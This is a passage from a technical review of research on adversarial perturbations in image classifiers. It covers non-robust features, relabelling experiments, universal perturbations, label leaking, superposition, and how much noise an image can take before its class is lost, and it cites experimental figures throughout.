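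Perturbations computed on one network tend to fool others, a property called transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with the ResNet-50. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled it. Architectures that learned more from the fixed-rule images were easier to fool. The same held when they counted an attack as successful only if the normally trained network predicted the target class.

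This correlation would be expected if the architectures differ in how readily they learn the ResNet-50's non-robust features. But it rests on only five points, and some general difference between the architectures could also produce it. Engstrom and colleagues add another point on the same trend line, using perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer. New networks also learned almost nothing from these perturbations.

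### Leakage of robust features

The random-target experiment has a weakness that the fixed-rule one avoids. A perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature but can shift it slightly. If the shift always points towards the new label, the new network may learn the robust feature from the shift.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with one feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, and the same is true of those labelled "dog", so without an attack the feature would average zero under either label. The attack raises the average to +0.1 among images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 among those labelled "dog". This difference is small but consistent over thousands of images, and a network that uses it has learned the correct rule for ordinary photographs. The fixed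 rule swaps the labels, so every image labelled "cat" is a dog with a value of −0.9, and a network that learns from this feature misclassifies every ordinary image.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage in the real datasets. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could prove that they withstand perturbations up to a length of 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten numbers per image, and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-target images and 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule images.

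The first figure, 23.5%, is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so robust features do leak. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, which makes the leak look larger. He also calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, since features that are not simple weighted sums might leak more. However, his features are provably robust only up to a budget of 0.25, and the attack had a budget of 0.5. Some of what he counted as leakage could therefore be non-robust signal at the attack's budget.

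The robust-network control gives a second, rougher estimate of leakage. With random targets, perturbations computed on the robust network still produced 25.2% accuracy, although they should contain few non-robust features. Leakage is a plausible reason for this accuracy, which is close to Goh's figure.

For the fixed-rule images, Goh's 6.81% is below chance, as expected from the example with cats and dogs. Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection for random targets and say it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-rule set. They argue that leakage can only lower the score on that set. Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. That makes 43.7% the better evidence of the two CIFAR-10 figures, and the gap between it and 63.3% should not be attributed to non-robust features without further tests.

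The fixed rule also settles a question about definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features among weighted sums of pixel values. For a weighted sum f with weights a, scaled to unit variance, the usefulness under attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − epsilon · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

Here ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the unscaled sum over the dataset, and ‖a‖\* is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the sum. For an L2 budget, ‖a‖\* is the ordinary length of a, and for an L-infinity budget it is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The formula uses the same subtraction as the earlier worked example, where usefulness fell from 0.90 to −0.06.

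Goh looked for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs, using the directions in which the images vary most independently of one another. No single direction was both useful and non-robust. The fine-grained ones were fragile but predicted the class poorly. Goh could make a useful non-robust feature either by adding up many fragile directions, each slightly correlated with the class, until the sum predicted it well, or by mixing a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one.

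Only the sum of many directions could have produced the fixed-rule result, because networks trained on perturbations of the mixture would fail on ordinary images. The 43.7% accuracy therefore suggests that delta contains something more like a sum of many faint patterns, each nearly useless on its own.

### One perturbation for many images

Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that pushes many images towards the same class. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using ResNet-18 networks on a ten-class selection from ImageNet.

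When magnified, the universal perturbations are much easier for people to interpret. Some contain recognisable dog heads, birds or outlines of cars, and the patches that fool the network most often also most resemble the target class. A universal perturbation still works, though less well, when shifted sideways, whereas an ordinary perturbation's success rate falls to chance (10%) after a shift of more than eight pixels.

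One might expect such patterns to teach a new network more about the class. They taught it much less. Park and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment with both kinds and searched for the best training settings. The best accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones. They then varied the number of images used to compute each perturbation:

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
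|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Using images from only one class hardly helped (23.9% accuracy), and using a single sub-class raised accuracy to just 27.1%. Sharing the pattern seems to lower accuracy more than the variety of the images does.

Park and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain less useful signal. Another explanation for the low score is that each repeated pattern works as a code for a label. A network that recognises ten or so fixed patterns can fit every training label without learning how deer vary from one photograph to the next. The perturbations could then contain more signal than the network extracted. Using the same pattern on many images does not rule out a large amount of signal in principle, since in the orthogonal-data theorem every image gets the same pattern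 up to its sign and the new network still learns the original boundary.

The transfer results favour the first explanation. Universal perturbations were less successful at pushing two independently trained networks, a second ResNet-18 and a VGG16, towards the target class. Those networks had never trained on the patterns, so they could not have learned a code. Under either explanation, whether people can recognise a class in delta is a poor guide to how much a network can learn from it.

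### Biomedical images

Photographs of animals and vehicles might contain an unusual amount of non-robust signal. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the random-target experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). They used 32-by-32-pixel images, an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and only the training images that the first network classified correctly.

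The new networks beat chance on all five datasets. They scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. These are balanced accuracies, which weight each class equally, so a very common class cannot inflate them as "dog" might in Restricted ImageNet. On PathMNIST, a normally trained network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. On PneumoniaMNIST, the adversarially trained network scored 83.68%, only about two points more than the network trained on mislabelled images. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 changed individual scores but not the overall result.

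Because the targets were random, Goh's objection applies here too. Some indirect evidence suggests that leakage is not the main explanation. When Mouton and colleagues attacked the new networks with AutoAttack, accuracy fell to practically zero. Ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and JPEG compression left accuracy only slightly above chance, except on PneumoniaMNIST. Networks that had learned mainly robust features should have stayed more accurate, as the adversarially trained networks did.

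The PneumoniaMNIST result may be stronger than it looks. The dataset has two classes, so if every target had to differ from the true class, every label was swapped and the experiment was the fixed-rule test. The paper is inconsistent about whether this happened. It describes the training set as consisting solely of adversarial examples, which requires every label to be wrong, but it also describes the visible features as uncorrelated with the new labels, which for two classes requires about half of the labels to be right.

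### Perturbations that reveal the true class

All of these experiments look for the target class in delta. In the label leaking described earlier, delta reveals the true class instead. Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 network on a mixture of clean ImageNet images and images attacked with FGSM, which uses the true label. They trained another with a one-step attack towards the class that the network considered least likely, which does not. Each network then faced the kind of attack it had trained on, with budgets given in steps out of 255:

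| Attack in training and testing | Clean images | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, from the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained on FGSM-perturbed images scored about ten to twelve points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. For such a network, a perturbation designed to move an image away from the class "panda" is evidence that the image shows a panda.

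Label leaking can also go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies it after one that did not. In an older network for handwritten digits, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented. Leaking can therefore occur even when accuracy is lower on attacked images than on clean ones, although higher accuracy on attacked images is a sure sign of it.

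Perturbation learning avoids this problem by testing on clean images. In the label-leaking experiment, the test images contain perturbations, so a network that can decode them scores well even if the code is unrelated to what the classes look like. Clean images contain no such code, so only patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs can raise the score.

### Correct labels on perturbed images

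If a network relies on the perturbation delta even when the photograph indicates a different class, perturbations should also be able to spoil a training set with correct labels. For example, someone could add a faint deer pattern to many photographs of cats and keep the label "cat". A network trained on these images may learn to associate the deer pattern with "cat" and then misclassify ordinary deer.

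Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that perturbed images with their original labels could not be used to train a classifier for natural images, whereas the same kind of images with their target labels could. Deliberately spoiling training data is called poisoning, and the owner of an image collection can use it defensively to publish images that people can look at but that are useless as training data. Fowl and colleagues report that their method was substantially more effective than earlier ones designed for that purpose, and they released a poisoned version of ImageNet.

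The result complements the fixed-rule experiment, in which the network did fairly well even though the photographs pointed to the wrong class and the perturbations to the right one. Here those roles are reversed, and the network does badly. In both cases the perturbations have more influence than their size would suggest. The poisoning result also shows that a perturbed image can be perfectly recognisable and correctly labelled, and still be a bad training example.

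*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which is mainly about making networks forget particular training images, reports a milder effect. A ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 was trained for 20 more epochs on the original images plus perturbed copies of a tenth of them, labelled with the network's wrong predictions. Test accuracy fell only slightly. The paper's explanation is that such images belong to the distribution the network has learned. A simpler explanation is that the network already made those predictions, so training on them changed little. The result is much weaker evidence of class-relevant signal than the success of a new network trained from scratch.

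### Training without labels

In every experiment so far, both the network that supplied the perturbations and the network that learned from them trained on labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features remain useful under other ways of training. They argue that a truly useful feature should work across training methods, and that a feature useful only in supervised classification is closer to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in the training data to trigger a particular label.

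They used a different dataset from Ilyas and colleagues, not the relabelled images. To make each image, Ilyas and colleagues took a labelled image x and an unrelated starting image, then adjusted the starting image until a standard network's last layer of features responded to it as it did to x. The adjusted image has x's label but still mostly resembles the starting image. In the original paper, a network trained on these images reached 87.68% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and had almost no robustness.

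Li and colleagues trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, on this dataset in three ways that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar features to altered copies of one image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then used labels to train a linear classifier on the encoder's features, and tested the encoder and classifier together on ordinary images. They calculated relative usefulness by dividing the resulting accuracy by that of the same method trained on ordinary images.

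On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness of non-robust features across the four training methods, including supervised training, was 0.307. For robust features, extracted the same way from a robust network, the lowest was 0.791. The contrast was sharper on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised training but 0.141 with the diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning.

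These results show that the features are hard to learn without labels, which is a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Most of what is visible in these images comes from the unrelated starting image. An encoder trained to fill in patches or remove noise does best by representing that visible content, since a faint pattern has little effect on its loss. The linear classifier can use only what the encoder has kept. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the usable information is low for this set of predictors, although the supervised result shows that it is present. Even 0.307 corresponds to above-chance accuracy if the same method scores more than about a third on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

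The comparison with a backdoor is also only partly accurate. A network that learned only a planted pattern would perform at chance on a clean test set, because the pattern does not occur in ordinary photographs, whereas networks trained on non-robust features perform far above chance.

The paper's transfer results are harder to explain away. Perturbations computed on a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to supervised DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 networks. They transferred poorly to encoders trained in other ways, even one with the same ResNet-50 architecture. So how a network was trained mattered more than its architecture, and the signal in the perturbations is at least partly specific to supervised classification. This limits how far one can call it a property of the data alone. Engstrom and colleagues had already disclaimed that view in 2019, writing that a dataset may contain useful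 non-robust features that some models never learn, though their example concerned differences between architectures.

### The target class and the original image

The fixed-rule experiment is the best evidence that adversarial perturbations carry more than an arbitrary code. A perturbation computed on a standard network contains patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class, and networks trained in a similar way can learn to use them.

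The experiment does not address the second question, because it never tests whether the new network can identify the true class of a perturbed image. The network's score would be the same kind of evidence even if the original photographs could not be recovered. Ilyas and colleagues came close to testing this when they made their feature-matched images from random noise instead of photographs. A network trained on those images still classified 45.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although the starting noise had no true class to recover.

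## Perturbations from which no class can be learned

The fixed-rule experiment shows that PGD puts patterns of the target class into its perturbations. But Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that a perturbation can fool a network without such patterns. He built perturbations that fool one network almost every time but from which a new network learns nothing about the target class.

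### Fooling one network and no others

An attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Other networks also associate blue with aeroplanes, so the same change may fool them too. Nakkiran wanted to keep such shared patterns out of delta. He trained a ResNet-18, f, on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. His attack lowers

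L(f, x + delta, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + delta, y)

where t is the target class and y the true class. The first term is an ordinary targeted attack on f. The second is low when the other ten networks still recognise the true class. A blue tint would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack has to exploit quirks of f.

Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network outside this group of eleven and repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them. The last two columns of the table give the retrained network's accuracy on ordinary test images, measured against the correct labels and against labels shifted by the training rule.

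| Attack | Fools f | Fools a fresh network | Retrained, correct labels | Retrained, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in L-infinity and 2.5 in L2, the latter five times the L2 budget of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained on Nakkiran's images mostly learned what the photographs show, so after training on cats labelled "deer", they classified ordinary cats as deer.

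With PGD under the L-infinity budget, the retrained network followed the photographs more often than the perturbations, the reverse of the original result (43.7% correct labels, 16.2% shifted). Engstrom and colleagues argued that a network would mostly follow the photographs if PGD leaked only a little class signal into delta, and this network did. The perturbations still carry some signal, because a network that used only the photographs would score close to 0% on the correct labels. But the signal's strength relative to the photograph evidently depends on the attack and training settings.

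For the same reason, a score of 2.5% does not prove that delta contains no target-class pattern. The photograph could outweigh a weak pattern, leaving the score unchanged. Random targets give a more sensitive test because the photographs no longer predict the labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. With random targets, Nakkiran's kind of perturbation gave 11.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 62.0% for PGD and 10% for guessing. With the fixed rule, Nakkiran's kind gave 7.8% and PGD gave 33.4%. Nakkiran's kind of perturbation therefore contains practically no learnable pattern of the target class.

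These perturbations may still contain a pattern of the true class, y. The second term of Nakkiran's loss pushes ten networks towards y, and strengthening whatever those networks associate with y may be an easy way to do that. Neither retraining test would reveal such a pattern, because it would reinforce the photograph under the fixed rule and be unrelated to the label with random targets.

### Black and white images

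Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint class patterns. Every image is either all black (pixel value −1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to ±0.1 added to each value, and about one label in ten is wrong. A classifier that uses brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per value, because the values in a black image start at −0.9 or lower and so can't rise above 0.

He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value could then flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

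Memorising wrong labels limits how large a change a network can withstand. Two black images differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel. If the network has memorised one black training image as "white", every other black image lies within 0.2 of an image that the network classifies as white. Any network that fits the wrong labels can therefore withstand changes of at most 0.2, instead of 0.9. The observed limit of 0.01 is twenty times smaller still, and must come from the way this particular network fits the noise.

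Brightness still gives the true class after such an attack, because a change of 0.01 is half a percent of the distance from black to white. The answer to the second question is therefore "yes" here, even though the attacked network misclassifies nearly every image.

According to Nakkiran, this dataset has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. He considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, there is another function that matches it on all the images that actually occur but changes abruptly between them, and the definition counts that function as a useful non-robust feature. This is a fair criticism of the definition, which also admits the mixtures that Goh described. It does not weaken the fixed-rule experiment, because that result does not depend on the definition of a feature.

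Engstrom and colleagues accepted both of Nakkiran's examples. They replied that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and are at least partly responsible for the vulnerability, not that all adversarial perturbations use features of the data. Earlier work had already proved that overfitting can also cause the vulnerability. Their main point was that fixing such faults will not be enough while networks also rely on fragile patterns that predict the class. Nakkiran agrees that both kinds of perturbation exist, so the remaining question is how common each is.

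### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues sort perturbations by how much they change other networks' predictions. For each attacked network, they trained four more in the same way from different starting weights and averaged the four networks' predictions. They measured how far a perturbation moves this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance (a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities), and divided the result by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A perturbation that scores 1 changes the predictions for a cat as much as replacing the cat with a deer would. They call a perturbation an adversarial bug if it scores near 0, which means that it hardly changes the other networks' predictions.

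The table shows the share of successful PGD perturbations that score below 0.05, for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The robust network was adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255.

| Budget | Standard network: robust accuracy | Standard network: bugs | Robust network: robust accuracy | Robust network: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | – | – |
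| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 78.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 2.3% |

The share of bugs depends heavily on the cut-off. For the standard network at 1/255, it is 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01 and 64.3% with one of 0.10. With either cut-off, bugs make up a sizeable share at small budgets and almost none at large ones, and the same broad trend appears on SVHN.

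These figures describe only the perturbations PGD finds, not all that exist. At 8/255, PGD finds almost no bugs in a standard network, yet Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images with the same budget. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the predictive patterns in the data shape the loss most strongly during training, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to use them once the budget is large enough.

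Two further experiments support the distinction. In the first, Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used on ordinary images in training to perturbed images. With PGD's perturbations, the attacked network still chose the target class 95.1% of the time. With Nakkiran's kind of perturbation, it chose the target class only 3.9% of the time and returned to the true class 85.7% of the time. The attacked network could thus recover the true class without a denoiser, although the push towards y in Nakkiran's loss may have helped.

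The other experiment used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly. At 3/255, the method cut the share of bugs from 32.3% to 8.0%, but it did not make the class patterns harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average L2 perturbation of 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The two weaknesses are probably different, since the method reduced one without changing the other.

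The score would wrongly count a real class pattern as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it, and a quirk as a feature if all five networks shared it. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes networks trained from different starting weights learn much the same features. They also acknowledge that perturbations probably lie on a spectrum between bugs and features.

### Overlapping features

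Superposition is one explanation for a network's quirks. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if the features share dimensions, but then they interfere with one another.

In an invented example, a network stores three features in two dimensions, using these directions:

- v₁ = (0.5, 0.87)
- v₂ = (0.5, −0.87)
- v₃ = (1, 0)

An input with feature strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃ produces the hidden state h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The network estimates the strength of feature i as the inner product of vᵢ with h, and ignores estimates below 0.3 because small ones are usually interference.

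Suppose an attacker raises feature 1 to 0.4 and leaves the others at zero. The readings are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2, so the network correctly detects only feature 1. If the attacker also raises feature 2 to 0.4, the hidden state becomes (0.4, 0) and the readings are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The network now detects feature 3, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 2.

Feature 3 alone, at a strength of 0.4, would produce the same hidden state, (0.4, 0). Later layers therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, but anyone with access to the input image can.

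Ordinary inputs rarely cause this problem if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. The attack also depends on how the network arranges the features. If another network stores the three features 120 degrees apart, the same two pushes give feature 3 a reading of −0.4, and the attack fails. A perturbation of this kind can therefore fool one network and no others, like Nakkiran's.

### Evidence from toy models and image networks

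Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input lists evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so the experimenters can check that an attack has not changed the true class. The network has to squeeze the input through m dimensions. In this linear network, the best L2 attack from class s to class t changes each piece of evidence i in proportion to

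vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that evidence, and w_t and w_s are the directions from which it reads the two classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the formula was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions.

With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, raising the number of classes from two to eight lowered robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1%. These results are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability by itself.

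In the same experiment, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When strong correlations between the inputs forced similar arrangements, 98% transferred. Transfer can therefore come partly from a shared way of storing features, which Crawford and colleagues' score does not account for.

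Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the source and target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Vulnerability hardly fell as the layer widened. At a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest, although accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability is not just due to a lack of capacity. The result also suggests that overlap in the last layer was not the main reason these networks failed, though features may still have overlapped in earlier layers.

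Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The linear score in the earlier worked example shows that it isn't necessary, because a perturbation of 8/255 would still reverse the score even if a network gave it a dimension of its own.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making the features sparser led the model to store more of them. As it stored more, it generally became more vulnerable, except for a dip when it stored features in opposite pairs.

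They couldn't control superposition in a real image network, so they looked for signs of it in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. PGD perturbations raised the number of active entries in the last stage from about 126 to 351, while one-step FGSM perturbations raised it only to 128. The PGD result is consistent with an attack that pushes many interfering features at once, but also with one that adds many real patterns of the target class.

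### Whether robust networks store fewer features

If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, one might expect adversarial training to reduce superposition. It did in Gorton and Lewis's toy models. In ResNet-18, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since reconstruction may become easier for other reasons.

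Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. He used the same kind of toy model, with 30 strong features (scaled by 6.0) as the robust ones and 70 weak features (scaled by 0.2) as the non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

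The experiment's design makes this striking match likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly five to eight times the value of an active weak feature, so an attacker could erase or invent such features at will. Dropping a weak feature also adds about 900 times less squared error than dropping a strong one. The model reconstructs its input and has no classes, so "non-robust" here describes features that are weak, rather than features that predict a class but are fragile. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates the original definition.

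Results on trained classifiers are more mixed. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from how evenly its activity is spread over a sparse autoencoder's entries. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, adversarial training raised this number by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many.

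So a network can become more robust while storing more features in the same space, which contradicts the simple claim that robustness requires less superposition. The result may still be consistent with Gorton and Lewis's measurements, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Bereska and colleagues found reductions on harder tasks. The arrangement of the features may matter more than their number. Gorton and Lewis also found that robust toy models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

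### A rival account or the same features

Non-robust features and superposition explain different things, so they can both apply to the same perturbation. The fixed-rule experiment shows that patterns in delta also predict the class of ordinary images, which is a fact about the data as well as the network. Superposition concerns how a network stores such patterns once it has learned them.

In the three-feature example, an attacker raises the reading of feature 3 the most for a given Euclidean length by pushing features 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 0.5 : 0.5 : 1, which are their overlaps with v₃. Feature 3 itself gets the largest push, so a new network trained on many such perturbations could learn that feature 3 goes with the target class, as in the fixed-rule experiment. An attacker who pushes only features 1 and 2 also exploits superposition and fools the same network, but these perturbations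 give a new network no example of feature 3.

Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that the retraining result occurs because perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not test this. Superposition alone would not predict the result. If attacks worked only by pushing unrelated features, networks trained on the resulting perturbations should do about as badly as networks trained on Nakkiran's.

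The accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is non-robust if a small change to the image can reverse it, however a network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that decide the class. Their artificial task favours this view, because each input value is already a feature and a small perturbation can change it only slightly. In a photograph, a feature may be a sum over thousands of pixels, and small changes to all of them can reverse it regardless of how the network stores it. A decisive test would remove the overlap between feature directions throughout an image network and attack it again, but Gorton and Lewis report knowing of no way to control superposition in real networks.

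## How much noise an image can take before its class is lost

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.25 per value changes the image by a Euclidean length of about 0.25 × √3072, or 13.9. An adversarial perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. Random noise of that length, with a sigma of about 0.03, lowers a standard network's accuracy by less than ten percentage points. A PGD attack limited to 8/255 per value lowered the accuracy of the standard network that Crawford and colleagues tested to 0.7%.

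### Why direction matters more than length

Noise changes a network's answer only if it pushes the image across a decision boundary. Gaussian noise moves the image along any direction chosen in advance by a random amount with standard deviation sigma, however many values the image has. If the boundary is flat, only movement perpendicular to it can change the answer. An attacker puts the whole length of delta into that direction.

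Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this geometry to predict how close the nearest adversarial error is. Suppose the boundary is flat and the network misclassifies a share mu of the noisy copies of an image. The distance from the image to the nearest error is then

d = −sigma · Φ⁻¹(mu)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so a network that errs this often at a sigma of 0.1 has an error at distance 0.23. On a CIFAR-sized image, the noisy copies themselves lie about 5.54 away, more than 20 times further.

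Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the sigma at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

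The formula is only a rough guide for a single image. At a sigma of 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label, "indri", at 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a firmer result, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share mu of the noisy copies of an image, and mu is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −sigma · Φ⁻¹(mu) of an error. This result does not bound the distance from the original image to an error.

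Robustness to attacks also does not guarantee robustness to noise. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resists small L-infinity perturbations, but it scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It apparently learned to round each pixel value to black or white, which works against small changes but not large ones.

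### What an ideal observer could still tell

Ford and colleagues assume that a noisy copy has the same true class as the original image. This is safe for slight noise but not for noise that hides the object. We can see what noise hides by imagining an ideal observer who knows x, delta and sigma exactly, receives a noisy image, and has to decide whether it started as x or as x + delta.

The best method is to measure how far the noisy image lies along the direction of delta. Under the two possibilities, this measurement follows bell curves with standard deviation sigma and centres |delta| apart, so the strength of the evidence is |delta|/sigma. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the observer is right with probability Φ(|delta|/(2 · sigma)). The same calculation applies to two photographs of different classes, with the distance between them in place of |delta|.

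The last row of this table uses an invented pair of photographs whose values typically differ by 0.2.

| Images to tell apart | Distance | Strength at sigma 0.25 | Strength at sigma 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x + delta, 8/255 at every value | 1.74 | 7.0 (right over 99.9% of the time) | 1.0 (69%) |
| x and x + delta, L2 budget of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 (84%) | 0.3 (56%) |
| Two photographs of different classes | 11.1 | 44 (practically always) | 6.4 (over 99.9%) |

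Noise with a sigma of 0.25 has eight times the norm of the 8/255 perturbation but leaves it almost perfectly detectable. Hiding the perturbation takes a sigma of around 1.74, which is more than the full pixel range from black to white. If much weaker noise defeats an attack, it does so without erasing the perturbation.

The calculation gives an upper limit on what any classifier could do. The observer could still tell the two photographs apart at a sigma of 1.74, but it has exact copies of both. A classifier has to recognise a cat it has never seen, using what it has learned from other cats. Measuring how much of the class a network can actually recover takes an experiment.

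### Accuracy at different noise levels

The table below combines two sets of measurements on CIFAR-10. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) tested a standard ResNet-18 on images with added uniform noise. Its accuracy without noise was 93.56%. Ford and colleagues trained a separate copy of a larger network at each level of Gaussian noise and tested it at that level.

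| Standard deviation of the noise | Euclidean length | Standard network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 1.0 | 92.6% | – |
| 0.025 | 1.4 | – | 94.8% |
| 0.040 | 2.2 | 85.2% | – |
| 0.058 | 3.2 | 70.7% | – |
| 0.075 | 4.2 | – | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 8.3 | – | 77.5% |
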